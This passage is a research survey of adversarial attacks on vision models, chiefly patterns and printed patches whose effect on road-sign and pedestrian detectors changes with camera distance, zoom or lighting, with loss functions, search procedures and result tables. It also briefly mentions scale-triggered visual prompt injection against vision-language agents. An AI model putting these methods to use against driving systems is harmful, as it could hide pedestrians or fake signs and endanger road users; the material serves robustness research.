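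Real scenes also differ from simulated ones in ways that have little to do with size. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested patches against models that control robots and found a larger gap when a patch had to transfer between simulated and physical settings. It attributes the larger gap to more clutter, stronger noise and motion blur, and more severe perspective distortion in the physical scenes.

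### Zoom without any perturbation

Zooming can change a model's output even when nobody has altered the object. In *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, Hu and Shi (2022) considered an attacker who controls a camera's zoom but leaves the scene alone. For each of six classifiers, they took 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly and searched for the most damaging enlargement. The share of photographs mislabelled ranged from 33.7% for ResNet-50 to 51.0% for the much older AlexNet. Some labels flipped back and forth. As a picture of a snail grew in equal steps, ResNet-50's label went from isopod to snail, back to isopod, back to snail and then to leaf beetle.

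Hu and Shi also photographed a road sign with a phone at different zoom settings. From 9 m straight ahead, ResNet-50 gave six different wrong labels at settings from 0.5 to 1.1 times, and "street sign" from 1.2 times upwards. From 12 m it was right at 1.5 times, wrong at 1.6 and right again from 1.7. These results are weaker evidence about cars than they seem, because ResNet-50 gives one label to the whole photograph, and some of its wrong labels, such as "lakeside", described the background. A driving system would first have to locate the sign. Still, any claim that a pattern makes a sign change class with distance needs a comparison with a clean sign filmed from the same distances.

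Zoom can also correct mistakes. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave each classifier 324 versions of every test photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted the photograph as solved if any version got the right label. ResNet-50's score rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and the best result for any classifier was 98.91%. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would solve 32.4% of photographs in 324 tries, but only 3.6% in 36. Given only the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%, so most of its errors depended on how the object was framed.

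More accurate classifiers lose a smaller share of their accuracy when images are shrunk. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank the input of 20 classifiers and recorded the smallest scale at which each kept a set share of its normal accuracy. On the fitted line, that scale is about 0.74 for a classifier with 70% normal accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Once accuracy was accounted for, the number of parameters explained almost no further variation in that scale.

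Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that shrinking pictures to 0.9 times their size changed 8% of the answers from GPT-4o and 6% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which are now old models.

The software around the model is part of the cause. Many of these systems cut an image into tiles or a grid, and the number of pieces depends on the image's size, so one extra row of pixels can change the whole arrangement. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared one-pixel resizes that change the arrangement with nearby ones that don't. Across seven models, the resizes that changed the arrangement switched answers between right and wrong more often, by an average of 5.59 percentage points. In 59.3% of 300 errors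 that the researchers traced to the arrangement, the models could still read out the correct information when told what to read, so lost detail had little to do with those errors.

The effect isn't universal. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), enlarging an object 1.4 times didn't change the typical size estimate of any of the 12 vision-language models, and it changed their accuracy by no more than two points. Shrinking the object to 0.6 times its original size lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 3 to 6 points.

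With current models, a closer view still helps. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested models on 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine close-up tiles raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 80.5%. Much of the gain came from undoing the shrinking that these services apply to large images, but Sonnet gained 5.3 points even on photographs it received at full size. Among the questions that a model got right only with tiles, the two Gemini models tested gave a confident wrong answer on the full photograph 43% to 48% of the time, and the two Claude models 5% to 9%.

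## Training one image to give different classes near and far

EOT uses the same target class in every view, but the same search can be run with a different target for each view. It might not find anything, since a single perturbation would have to produce several different answers. But Fort (2023) found in *Multi-attacks* that a single perturbation can produce far more than two different answers from an ordinary image classifier.

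### One perturbation for 160 pictures

Fort took n different pictures, X₁ to Xₙ, drew a random target class c for each, and looked for one perturbation P that would send every picture to its own target. The search minimises the average cross-entropy

(1/n) · sum over i of CE( f(Xᵢ + P), cᵢ )

where f is the classifier and CE( f(X), c ) is the cross-entropy for class c when the classifier receives X. The main target was ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes. In batches of about 160 pictures or fewer, every picture reached its target within 200 steps. Larger batches gave more successes in total but never a full set, probably because the optimiser concentrated on the easier pictures.

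Finer perturbations could change the class assigned to more pictures. Fort resized the pictures to a chosen resolution, added a perturbation of the same resolution, and rescaled the result to the 224 by 224 pixels that ResNet-50 takes. In a batch of 1,024 pictures, the number of successful attacks rose roughly with the logarithm of the resolution. The largest change to any colour value shrank but stayed well above 8 out of 255, the usual limit in research. Since the classifier always received 224 by 224 pixels, the test mostly measured how much fine detail the attacker could use. An attacker therefore has more freedom in the near view of a sign than in the far one.

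Fort's pictures were unrelated, whereas the near and far views of a sign show the same object. One of Fort's side experiments came closer to that situation by using 64 copies of a single picture, each with different random noise. When the noise was weak, the copies were nearly identical, and no single perturbation could send them to 64 different classes. They behaved like unrelated pictures only once the noise was so strong that the classifier no longer recognised the original. Distance changes the perturbation as well as the picture, so this limit may not apply to distance-dependent images.

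### Strength is not distance

Fort also made images whose class depends on how strongly the perturbation is applied. Starting from one picture X, Fort searched for a perturbation P such that X + P, X + 2P, X + 3P and so on would each receive a different chosen class. This worked for five multiples of P on a 32-pixel picture of an aeroplane, and for ten on a sharper picture of a container ship. Between whole multiples, the image received the class of a neighbouring multiple, so a small error in strength did not break the effect. When every multiple had the same target class, the search found a P that kept the image in one wrong class from P to 60P and, without further training, up to about 160P.

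Fort calls this last pattern "scale-independent", but "scale" there means the multiplier, not image size. Multiplying P strengthens the whole pattern without changing the picture underneath. Moving the camera back shrinks the picture and the pattern together, and both lose fine detail. Haze is closer to a multiplier, but it fades the sign along with the pattern. In the hazy air of the earlier example, approaching from 60 m to 10 m strengthens the pattern by a factor of only 1.6.

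### A rough count of the classes within reach

To explain why so many targets fit into one perturbation, Fort sketched a toy model. Suppose that N regions surround each picture, all within reach of a small change, and that the classifier is confident of some class in each. A random perturbation that lands in a region hits the right class, out of C classes, with probability 1/C. For n pictures at once the probability is (1/C)ⁿ, so a perturbation that works for all of them should exist if

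N · (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, which means N ≥ Cⁿ

With 1,000 classes and 100 pictures, N is 10³⁰⁰. Two targets would need only a million regions by the same formula, or 2,500 for a sign classifier with 50 classes.

The 160 pictures were measured, but the figure of 10³⁰⁰ regions comes from a formula. It assumes that every perturbation lands in a confident region, that all classes are equally likely, and that the outcomes for different pictures are independent. The last assumption plainly fails for two views of one sign. Fort also warns that successes picked out of a batch of 1,024 may overstate n, because they are the easy cases. The estimate makes it unsurprising that two targets fit into one perturbation, but it can't show that they fit into one printed sign.

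### The objective for two distances

Let T_d stand for everything that happens to the sign's appearance between the road and the model when the camera is at distance d: shrinking, blurring, sampling and resizing. Let y(d) be the class the attacker wants at that distance. The search then looks for the P, within its limit, that minimises

sum over distances d of CE( f( T_d(x + P) ), y(d) )

If y(d) is the same class at every distance, this is EOT and produces a distance-robust image. Setting y(d) to one class for far distances and another for near ones produces a distance-dependent image instead.

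Tan and colleagues published this objective in 2024 for image transformations in general, including digital resizing. Applying it to a road sign only requires letting T_d describe a camera. They also averaged the loss over a small range around each chosen size. Without that averaging, the class might hold only at the exact sizes used in the search, as happened with the cat image trained on five fixed zoom levels.

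Shrinking and blurring are linear operations, so the view of the sum is the sum of the views:

T_d(x + P) = T_d(x) + T_d(P)

Fort's experiments use the same P on different pictures. On a road, the views of the sign are nearly alike, at least after software resizes them, but the model receives P in a different form at each distance. From far away, it receives only the coarse part. Two views of the same object can therefore receive different classes, even though 64 nearly identical copies could not.

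### Three classes at three sizes

Tan and colleagues tested the objective on 1,000 photographs, with three random target classes for each: one for sizes around half the original, one around the original size and one around 1.5 times. No colour value could change by more than 8 out of 255. They attacked eight classifiers with full access to each, and measured how often the model gave the class meant for that size:

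| Classifier | Around 0.5 times | Around 1 time | Around 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Inception v3 | 61.9% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| ViT-L/32 | 61.0% | 68.4% | 68.7% |

Ordinary mistakes can't explain these figures. ResNet-50 mislabelled about 31% of the clean photographs at half size, but it would pick a randomly chosen class by chance only about once in a thousand times. The rates count each size separately. ResNet-50's rates imply that at least 85% of attempts would succeed at all three sizes, but ViT-L/32's rates don't guarantee a similar minimum.

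Scaling an image from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original size reproduces only the change in size during an approach from 60 m to 20 m. Enlarging a stored photograph adds no detail, so the change of class between 1 and 1.5 times must come from the network's sensitivity to size. A two-stage sign reader removes most of the difference in size by resizing every crop to the same dimensions. The crops still differ in sharpness, and another of their experiments is closer to this case. They kept the size fixed and blurred the photographs by three different amounts, with a separate target class for each. From least to most blur, ResNet-50 gave the intended class in 99.9%, 98.9% and 98.9% of cases, and ViT-L/32 did so in 91.7%, 66.2% and 53.8%.

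Success fell as the researchers added targets, up to 25 per image. Of the three models in that test, ResNet-50 allowed the most targets per image and ViT-L/16 the fewest. The images also transferred poorly to other models when small. Four other classifiers, given perturbations made on ResNet-50, chose the intended class in 29% to 68% of cases at the two larger sizes but only 12% to 40% at half size, even though the test allowed three tries at slightly different sizes. A black-box attacker would therefore probably find the far class harder to produce.

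The same method worked on detectors, where Tan and colleagues present it as a way to protect privacy. Their perturbation leaves objects detectable in the ordinary picture but hides them when someone zooms in 2 to 2.5 times. Faster R-CNN missed 89% of the objects in that zoom range and still found 94% outside it. DETR, a transformer-based detector, missed only 54% in the range and found 77% outside it. The equivalent on a road would be a sign that a car detects at 50 m but misses between 25 m and 20 m. All of these tests used digital files, so they did not include the effects of printing, daylight or a camera lens.

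### A toy sign with four pixels

Four pixels are enough to show how the class can flip. Let the near camera record a strip of the sign as

0, 2, 0, 2

From twice as far away, each pixel covers two of these, so the camera records their averages:

1, 1

Now take a very simple classifier. It computes the mean of the strip and a fine component, which is how far the first pixel of each pair lies above or below the mean. Its score is

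score = mean + 3 · fine component

The road sign and the classifier are the same in both views. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. In the far view the two pixels are equal, so the fine component is 0. The mean is 1, so the score is +1 and the class is A. In the near view the mean is still 1, but the fine component is 0 − 1 = −1, so the score is 1 − 3 = −2 and the class is B.

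If the probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a plain grey strip of 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total training loss of 1.63, made up of 0.31 for class A in the far view and 1.31 for class B in the near view. The striped strip lowers the total to 0.44, and all of the reduction comes from the near view.

The near camera records the coarse pattern too, so the fine part has to outweigh it. In the toy example, three times the fine component must be larger than the mean. Printing limits the fine component because a print can't be darker than black ink or brighter than the paper. If black is 0 and white is 2, a strip with a mean of 1.6 has room for stripes of only 0.4 above and below it. They bring the near score down to 1.6 − 3 × 0.4 = +0.4, which is still class A. With this classifier, no strip with a mean of 1.5 or more can flip, so raising the mean to make the far reading more certain eventually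 makes it impossible to change the class up close.

The weight of 3 is invented, and with a weight of 1 this strip would not flip either. Real networks learn their own weights for coarse and fine patterns, and these vary across the image. The blur experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that ResNet-50, at least, gives fine detail enough weight that changes of 8 out of 255 can decide the class.

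The toy resembles Fort's multiples of P if software resizes every crop of the sign to the same dimensions and the pattern has a single level of fineness. As the camera gets closer, it then records the same coarse picture with more and more of the same fine pattern added, much as Fort added P in growing amounts. Fort's images changed class up to ten times as the amount grew, so a sign might change class more than once as the car approaches. Fort didn't test this, and the range of amounts would be small for a sign, because a camera can never record more than the full contrast of the print.

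### Where the class changes, and why it may flicker

A real approach doesn't jump from far to near. The contrast of the fine pattern rises gradually as the sign grows in the frame. If h is the share of that contrast the camera records, the toy score becomes

score = 1 − 3h

and the class changes when h reaches one third. Put the stripes on the example sign, 0.75 m wide, with 25 cycles across it and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Assume that the lens spreads each point into a bell-shaped blob with a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels, and that each pixel averages the light falling on it.

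| Distance | Contrast recorded | Toy score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11% | +0.68 | A |
| 25 m | 21% | +0.36 | A |
| 20 m | 38% | −0.13 | B |
| 15 m | 58% | −0.73 | B |
| 10 m | 78% | −1.35 | B |

The sign changes class at about 21 m. This distance is inversely proportional to the number of cycles in the pattern, so a coarser pattern would change class farther away. The distance also depends on the camera. If the blob's standard deviation is 0.9 pixels instead of 0.6, the same sign changes class at about 15 m. An attacker who doesn't know the camera, or can't predict the state of the windscreen, could therefore choose the two classes more reliably than the distance at which the change happens.

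The label may flicker around that place. The toy score falls by only about 0.1 per metre between 25 m and 20 m, so if noise and changing light shift it by 0.2 in either direction, the class is uncertain over roughly 4 m of road. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, or three frames at ten frames per second.

What the camera records also depends on how its pixels line up with the image. If stripes are exactly one pixel wide and their edges match the pixel edges, the camera records 0, 2, 0, 2, but if they are off by half a pixel, it records 1, 1, 1, 1. A car's vibration can switch the recorded pattern from one to the other between frames.

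Another problem with real networks is that the loss controls the label only at the distances included in the search. Tan and colleagues left gaps between their three size ranges, from 0.6 to 0.9 times and from 1.1 to 1.4 times. If half size corresponds to 60 m, the first gap runs from 50 m to 33 m. They found that the loss for each target was lowest within its own range, and that it was more sensitive to small changes in size than in blur. In a gap, the model may give either of the neighboring target classes or one the attacker did not choose. Even an unaltered picture's label can flip back and forth as the picture grows, as happened when Hu and Shi digitally enlarged a picture of a snail. An attacker could close the gap by extending the two ranges until they meet, but the search would then have to make the model give different labels to two almost identical pictures, which failed with Fort's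 64 faintly noisy copies.

Some digital attacks do have a fairly narrow transition. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes images with hidden content that vision-language models recover only after the images are heavily shrunk. Success fell by an average of 41 percentage points when the shrunken image was 128 pixels wide instead of 64. A car would still have to cover half the remaining distance to a sign for the sign's width in the camera image to double.

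### Printed patches that switch on a different cue

The most similar physical experiment varies the lighting instead of the distance. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) printed a patch for a stop sign, designed to make a detector read the sign correctly in ordinary light, miss it under light of one colour, and report a traffic light under light of another. The loss has the same form as the two-distance objective, but with one term for each lighting condition instead of each distance. In a second version, an object near the sign, such as a traffic cone, triggers the change instead of the lighting.

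They photographed the coloured-light patch outdoors with a camera on a small ground vehicle:

| Result | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading without coloured light | 84.4% | 83.8% | 93.7% |
| Sign missed under the first colour | 98.9% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| "Traffic light" under the second colour | 60.2% | 58.8% | 69.2% |
| All goals together | 45.5% | 48.7% | 36.7% |
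| All goals together, in digital simulation | 85.9% | 71.9% | 80.3% |

So a fixed printed pattern can produce different chosen results under different conditions, but outdoors it achieved all of them less than half the time. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the real coloured light did not match the simulated light. But the combined figure for Faster R-CNN is odd, because if all three separate rates came from the same frames, at least 59% of them would have met every goal.

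The choice of classes affected the success rate in tests where the cue was a nearby object instead of distance. In simulated tests on three detectors, switching between a correct reading and a hidden sign worked in 70% to 90% of cases, while switching between two wrong results, a fire hydrant and a hidden sign, worked in only 42% to 55%. If distance works the same way, a sign that detectors read correctly from far away and wrongly from close up would be easier to make than one with two wrong classes. The gap almost disappeared for models that label every pixel of an image, so it may depend on the kind of model.

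*SwitchPatch* also offers a proof that such patches are feasible, but it only proves that some perturbation has the lowest possible total loss. This follows from the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. That lowest loss may still be too high to meet every goal. The paper also argues that an extra goal can shrink the set of perturbations that meet all the goals but never enlarge it, because that set is the overlap of the sets that meet each goal. This argument is sound and also applies to distance.

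Jiang and colleagues treated distance only as an obstacle, and weighted their search towards small images of the sign so that the patch would work from farther away. When the vehicle drove towards the sign from 15 m, YOLOv3 reported a traffic light under the second colour in 63.0% of cases between 3 m and 6 m, but in 46.6% between 9 m and 15 m. The share of missed signs under the first colour hardly changed with distance.

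An attacker can also use a display instead of a print. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a near-infrared display on traffic signs and tested it on 12 models at distances of up to 20 m. People can't see the light, and the attacker can change the content remotely. The attacker can therefore directly control when the class changes, but the display needs powered equipment on the sign and an operator. A distance-dependent print would instead change class as the car moves.

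### No direct test on a printed sign

As of December 2026, no one seems to have printed a sign designed to be classified as one chosen class from far away and another from close up, filmed it from an approaching camera, and published the results. Existing experiments each did only part of this. Tan and colleagues produced chosen classes at chosen sizes, but only in digital files. The printed stickers and "sports ball" signs of 2017 and 2018 changed class with distance, but by accident and in single photographs. *SwitchPatch* combined a printed pattern with chosen results, but used a cue other than distance.

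Most physical research still has the opposite aim. *VIPA* (2026) projects patterns onto objects so that several classifiers give a wrong label from many viewpoints. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) treats changes of scale as something that weakens a patch, and notes that they have received little attention. Some printed patterns have separate parts for near and far views, but both parts serve the same goal. Researchers who test several distances tend to pool the results. MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed a real speed limit sign with printed patches from four distances between 0.76 m and 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the researchers' own method did so in 12 of 16. Those totals don't show whether any classifier's answer changed with distance.

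A printed version would probably work some of the time, since each step has worked separately, but probably less often than the digital results suggest. The combined success of *SwitchPatch* dropped by 23 to 44 percentage points between simulation and the road, even though that patch did not depend on fine detail to switch. A distance-dependent sign does depend on fine detail, which printing, lens blur and resizing all weaken before they affect the coarse shapes. If they weaken it too much, the classifier will still assign the far class at close range rather than the correct one.

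## Separate patterns for near and far views

Printed patterns with separate parts for near and far views already exist, and one has hidden pedestrians from a detector about 40 m away. Researchers divided the patterns to get the same wrong result at every distance, since earlier ones had worked over only part of the range. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) set a small pattern in the middle of a large one. Cheng and colleagues used the coarse shapes of a single pattern for long range and its fine texture for short range.

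### A small pattern inside a large one

The nested pattern is an appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there. It is a 60 cm square poster that YOLOv3 reports as a stop sign.

YOLOv3 has separate parts for large, medium and small objects, and it reports an object if any of the three finds one. Zhao and colleagues attacked only the part for small objects, which they considered the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels. That part divides the frame into 52 by 52 cells. If software shrinks the frame to 416 pixels wide, a common input size for YOLOv3, each cell is 8 pixels wide. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels before shrinking would then show the poster about 10 pixels wide at 25 m and 52 pixels wide at 5 m. The whole poster is little bigger than one cell at 25 m and can pass for a small object, but at 5 m it spans more than six cells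 and only its middle is still small enough to pass for one.

The search starts from random noise and repeats this step on the poster X:

X ← clip( X − a · M · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to X) )

Here a is the step size and M is a mask. When the simulated poster is smaller than a set size, M is 1 everywhere and the step changes the whole poster. When it is larger, M is 1 in the middle and 0 around it, so the step changes only the middle. The paper describes two patterns assembled into one, but this rule updates a single image throughout.

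The loss for each simulated view is

1 − C + β · sum over classes j of (p_j − y_j)²

C is the detector's confidence that there is an object at the cell containing the poster's centre, and p_j is the probability it gives to class j. The target y_j is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and β sets the weight of the second part. The poster's position changes from view to view, so the search recomputes the cell each time.

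Zhao and colleagues wrote that the two areas should not interfere with each other. The mask stops near views from changing the outer part, but far views still change the middle. This may do little harm, because from far away the middle covers only a few pixels and its average colour probably matters more than its detail.

### Results for the nested poster

The researchers filmed the poster outdoors with two phones and ran YOLOv3 on the videos. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames between 5 m and 10 m, at every angle up to 60 degrees. Between 10 m and 15 m, it detected one in over 70% of frames at angles up to 45 degrees. From straight ahead, the detection rate stayed above 80% out to 25 m. On a sunny day, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 m, which the researchers attributed to reflections.

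They also filmed the poster with a phone from a moving car, starting 25 m away. On a straight road, the attack worked in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. At a crossroads where the car turned left, it worked in 81% and 78% of frames at those speeds. These are good results for the time, since Eykholt and colleagues had tested their appearing attack only within 3 m, though an attack from the same paper later failed to change how a simulated car drove.

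The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 92.4%, comes from a different attack, in which stickers hid a real stop sign indoors. Outdoors, the hiding stickers became less effective as the camera approached, while the poster became more effective. Averaged over four angles, the stickers worked in 89% of frames between 20 m and 25 m and 70% between 10 m and 15 m. Part of that difference is not due to the stickers, because YOLOv3 also missed an ordinary stop sign in about 15% of frames between 20 m and 25 m.

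The main gap in the evidence is that nobody compared the nested poster with a plain one made in the same way, although Zhao and colleagues did measure how much two of their other techniques contributed to the hiding attack. Their results show that a nested poster can work from close range out to 25 m, but a plain one might have done as well. The poster's success also depended on the detector. On the outdoor videos, it fooled Faster R-CNN in 48% of frames and Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector, in 56%, but the single-stage detector SSD in only 8%.

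### Simulating a distant camera

Cheng and colleagues call their method the Full-Distance Attack. A pedestrian holds a printed sheet, 72 cm by 50 cm, that is meant to stop the detector from finding them at any distance. Earlier searches simulated distance by shrinking the digital pattern. A real print seen from far away looks different from a shrunken file, and the difference grows with distance, so those searches optimised the pattern using an inaccurate image of the distant print.

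To correct this, the researchers wrote a converter that takes a close-up picture and produces its appearance at a chosen distance. It works in four steps:

1. Haze shifts every colour towards the colour of the sky, following the exponential formula given earlier.
2. The blur in front of the sensor averages the light over a small circle around each point.
3. Each sensor element averages the light over a small square and records one value, so the picture shrinks.
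4. Eight filters imitate the camera's software, adjusting brightness, saturation, sharpness, exposure, contrast, highlights and shadows, vibrance and colour temperature.

Since blur covers more of a distant object than of a near one, the converter scales it up before shrinking the picture:

blur applied to the original = blur on the sensor · (original height / height at the chosen distance)

If the original is 200 pixels tall and the distant view is 20, a blur 1.5 pixels wide on the sensor becomes a blur 15 pixels wide on the original. Shrinking the image before blurring it would give a different result, because fine stripes could turn into false coarse ones before the blur removed them. The search might then build an attack on shapes that a real camera never records.

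The converter has only 15 adjustable numbers. To set them, the researchers printed 45 images and photographed them at seven distances from 4 m to 40 m, over five days. On other printed images, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error of plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. No single step in the converter accounts for most of the improvement. Removing the software filter step raised the average error to 0.12, also removing the camera blur step raised it to 0.13, and also removing the haze step raised it to 0.14.

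### The conflict between near and far

The search lowers the detector's confidence in the pedestrian, and the overlap between its box and the person, at seven distances at once. Even with realistic views, patterns that worked well from far away did worse close up, and vice versa. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the coarse shapes were the cause. Fine texture can mislead the detector only close up, so at long range the attack depends only on the coarse shapes. If the detector is vulnerable to one set of coarse shapes when the person is large in the frame and another when the person is small, one pattern can't provide both.

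To check for a conflict, they ran the search twice with identical settings but different random starting patterns. One resulting pattern worked better at long range and the other at short range. In simulation, the two patterns hid the pedestrian in only 56% and 43% of cases on average. This doesn't prove that coarse shapes were the cause, but the remedy based on that idea helped.

The remedy has two parts. For near views, the search uses smaller pieces cut from the pattern, which makes it harder for those views to alter the overall design. The search also runs in two stages. It trains mostly on distant views first, to settle the coarse shapes, and then mostly on near views, with an added penalty:

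sum over blur levels b of σ_b · ‖ blur_b(P₂) − blur_b(P₁) ‖²

P₁ is the finished pattern from the first stage, and P₂ is the one the search is now changing. Blurring removes fine texture, so the penalty applies only to changes in the coarse shapes. The weights σ_b are larger for stronger blurs, which protects the coarsest shapes most. In the four-pixel toy sign, changing a plain grey strip of 1, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 2, 0, 2 would add no penalty if the blur averaged each pair of pixels, since every pair in both strips averages to 1.

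Ablation tests, which remove parts of a method, measured the effects of the converter and the remedy separately. In physical tests against YOLOv5, a pattern made with neither hid the pedestrian in 22% of cases on average. Adding the converter raised this to 65%, and adding the remedy as well raised it to 74%. Simulating the camera properly therefore mattered much more than separating coarse from fine. In simulation, the full method reached 73%, which fell to 66% without the smaller pieces and to 56% when the second stage was also removed. Adding more random variation in colour and noise was no substitute for simulating the camera. An older method's success rate fell from 22% with its normal amount of variation to 10% with three times as much and 8% with ten times as much.

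### Hiding a pedestrian from 5 m to 50 m

The main physical tests ran from 3.5 m to 41 m, with three people in three places and about 30 photographs of each at every distance. A second test used distances in between and a little beyond. The table gives the share of pedestrians that YOLOv5 missed in that second test:

| Distance | Full-Distance pattern | Random colours | No sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
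| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The reported average of 76% includes 50 m, where the detector missed almost everyone anyway. Over the six distances up to 38 m, the average is about 74%.

The pattern was weakest close up, where the camera records its fine texture best. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this. The coarse shapes fixed in the first stage may suit distant views, and the fine texture may not be able to compensate for them close up. Or the detector may have plenty of other evidence of a nearby pedestrian, such as a face and legs. Even so, a car at 50 km/h can't stop within 9 m, so it could still hit a pedestrian it detects only at that range.

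The attack also worked on two other phone cameras, with average success rates of 68% and 72%. The pattern made against YOLOv5 hid pedestrians from six other detectors in only 26% to 63% of cases, but a pattern made to work against two versions of Mask R-CNN hid them from the other five detectors in 75% to 87% of cases.

These rates depend on what counts as a miss. The tests counted a pedestrian as found only if the area shared by the detector's box and the person was at least half of the total area they covered. Cheng and colleagues also had clothes made from their patterns, and by this rule the clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in 76% of cases. When any overlapping box counted as a detection, the figure fell to 38%, because YOLOv5 had drawn small boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern. For clothes made to fool two other detectors, the figures fell only slightly, from 71% to 68% and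 from 73% to 67%.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual success rates overstate the danger because a car would still slow down for a small or badly placed box. Their measure counts a person as missed only if no box touches them. The objection is reasonable, but their measure is also more lenient in one respect, because it counts an attack on an image as successful if the detector misses just one of the people in it. For one earlier patch, tested on seven driving datasets, the new measure gave a success rate of 51% and the usual one 46%.

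### Using the separation for two classes

Both attacks suggest that near and far behaviour can be controlled partly separately. The evidence is better for the Full-Distance Attack because its experiments tested what the separation added. Neither attack shows a flip between two chosen classes. In terms of the two-distance objective, both use the same target for near and far views.

Giving the near views a different target would require only a small change to either search, but it would probably make the problem much harder. When both parts of the pattern have the same goal, any effect of the coarse shapes on the near view may help. When the goals differ, that effect works against the near class, as the mean did in the toy sign.

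Another problem with the nested poster is that if its middle were optimised for "speed limit" and the whole poster for "stop", the near view would contain both patterns. The part of YOLOv3 for small objects might report a speed limit sign in the middle, while the part for larger objects reported a stop sign around it. Zhao and colleagues could ignore this because a second stop sign would only have helped them. An attacker who wanted only one class reported at a time would also have to prevent the other parts of the detector from reporting the speed limit sign at close range.

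### Recent measurements of patches at different distances

For a distance-dependent sign, it matters how fast a printed pattern loses its effect as the camera moves back. *AdvScene* measured this on seven real objects: three road signs and four other items such as books and binders. The researchers photographed each object from many positions and built a 3D reconstruction of the scene. They added an adversarial patch to the reconstruction, stuck a print of the same patch on the real object, and compared the two from matching positions. For a third version, they pasted the patch onto the picture as a flat overlay, as EOT usually does.

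The table gives the share of views in which an image classifier chose the attacker's class, first with the camera within 15 degrees of straight ahead and then, in the last row, more than 45 degrees to the side:

| View | Real photographs | 3D reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| 1 m to 3 m | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
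| Under 1 m, from the side | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |

In the real photographs, the success rate fell by more than half beyond 3 m. These distances are short for a road, but the patches covered only about a fifth of each object, and some of the objects were small. The reconstruction matched the photographs well up to 3 m but greatly overestimated success beyond that, probably because the object covered fewer pixels and small errors mattered more. Its success rate over all views was within one percentage point of the rate in the photographs, which hides the error at long range.

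The same researchers tested patches meant to hide traffic signs in reconstructions of 28 real driving scenes from Waymo. As the view moved away from the one used to make the patch, the effect faded faster than it did around everyday objects. It also faded unevenly, because a car passes roadside signs on one side. The researchers had no printed patches in these scenes to compare with.

*AdvScene* also has evidence on which parts of EOT matter. Patches made without EOT almost never worked away from the original view. Simulating changes of size, angle and position brought most of the improvement, while simulating only blur and noise, or only a lower camera resolution, brought almost none. The large gain from the Full-Distance converter is compatible with this, because the converter added blur on top of changes in size. In *AdvScene*, too, patches made with all the simulated changes worked over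 a wider range of distances than those made with the geometric changes alone.

The share of the frame that the target fills can also matter. Cao and colleagues point out that most patches against person detectors are trained on pictures about 600 pixels wide, and that pedestrians fill a much smaller part of a driving camera's frame. They added empty borders to half of their training pictures, so each person stayed the same size in pixels but filled less of the picture. Together with a new loss, this raised the average success of patches made on YOLOv2 from 36% to 48% across the seven driving datasets, by their own measure. All of these tests were digital.

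Some patterns weaken much less than others. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, tested fake stop signs that an image generator had produced from descriptions such as "a blue stop sign" or "a square stop sign". The signs filled about 30% of the picture in the near view and 5% in the far view, which corresponds to moving the camera about 2.4 times as far away. The figures are average rates, over many viewing angles, at which detectors accepted the fakes as stop signs:

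| What the description changed | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% | 87.3% |
| Shape | 51.7% | 20.4% |
| Colour | 67.8% | 52.7% |
| Pattern (checks or dots) | 68.6% | 73.0% |
| Text and pattern | 71.5% | 65.6% |
| Shape and pattern | 58.6% | 28.4% |

Signs with the wrong colour and signs with added checks or dots did about equally well close up, but from farther away the signs with checks or dots did 20 points better. This is probably because the checks and dots blur away with distance and leave a red octagon, while a blue sign stays blue. The rise from 68.6% to 73.0% is small and may be chance. Still, the table fits the idea that coarse features determine how a sign is read from afar. A square sign with the right colour and lettering passed for a stop sign about half the time up close but only a fifth of the time from afar.

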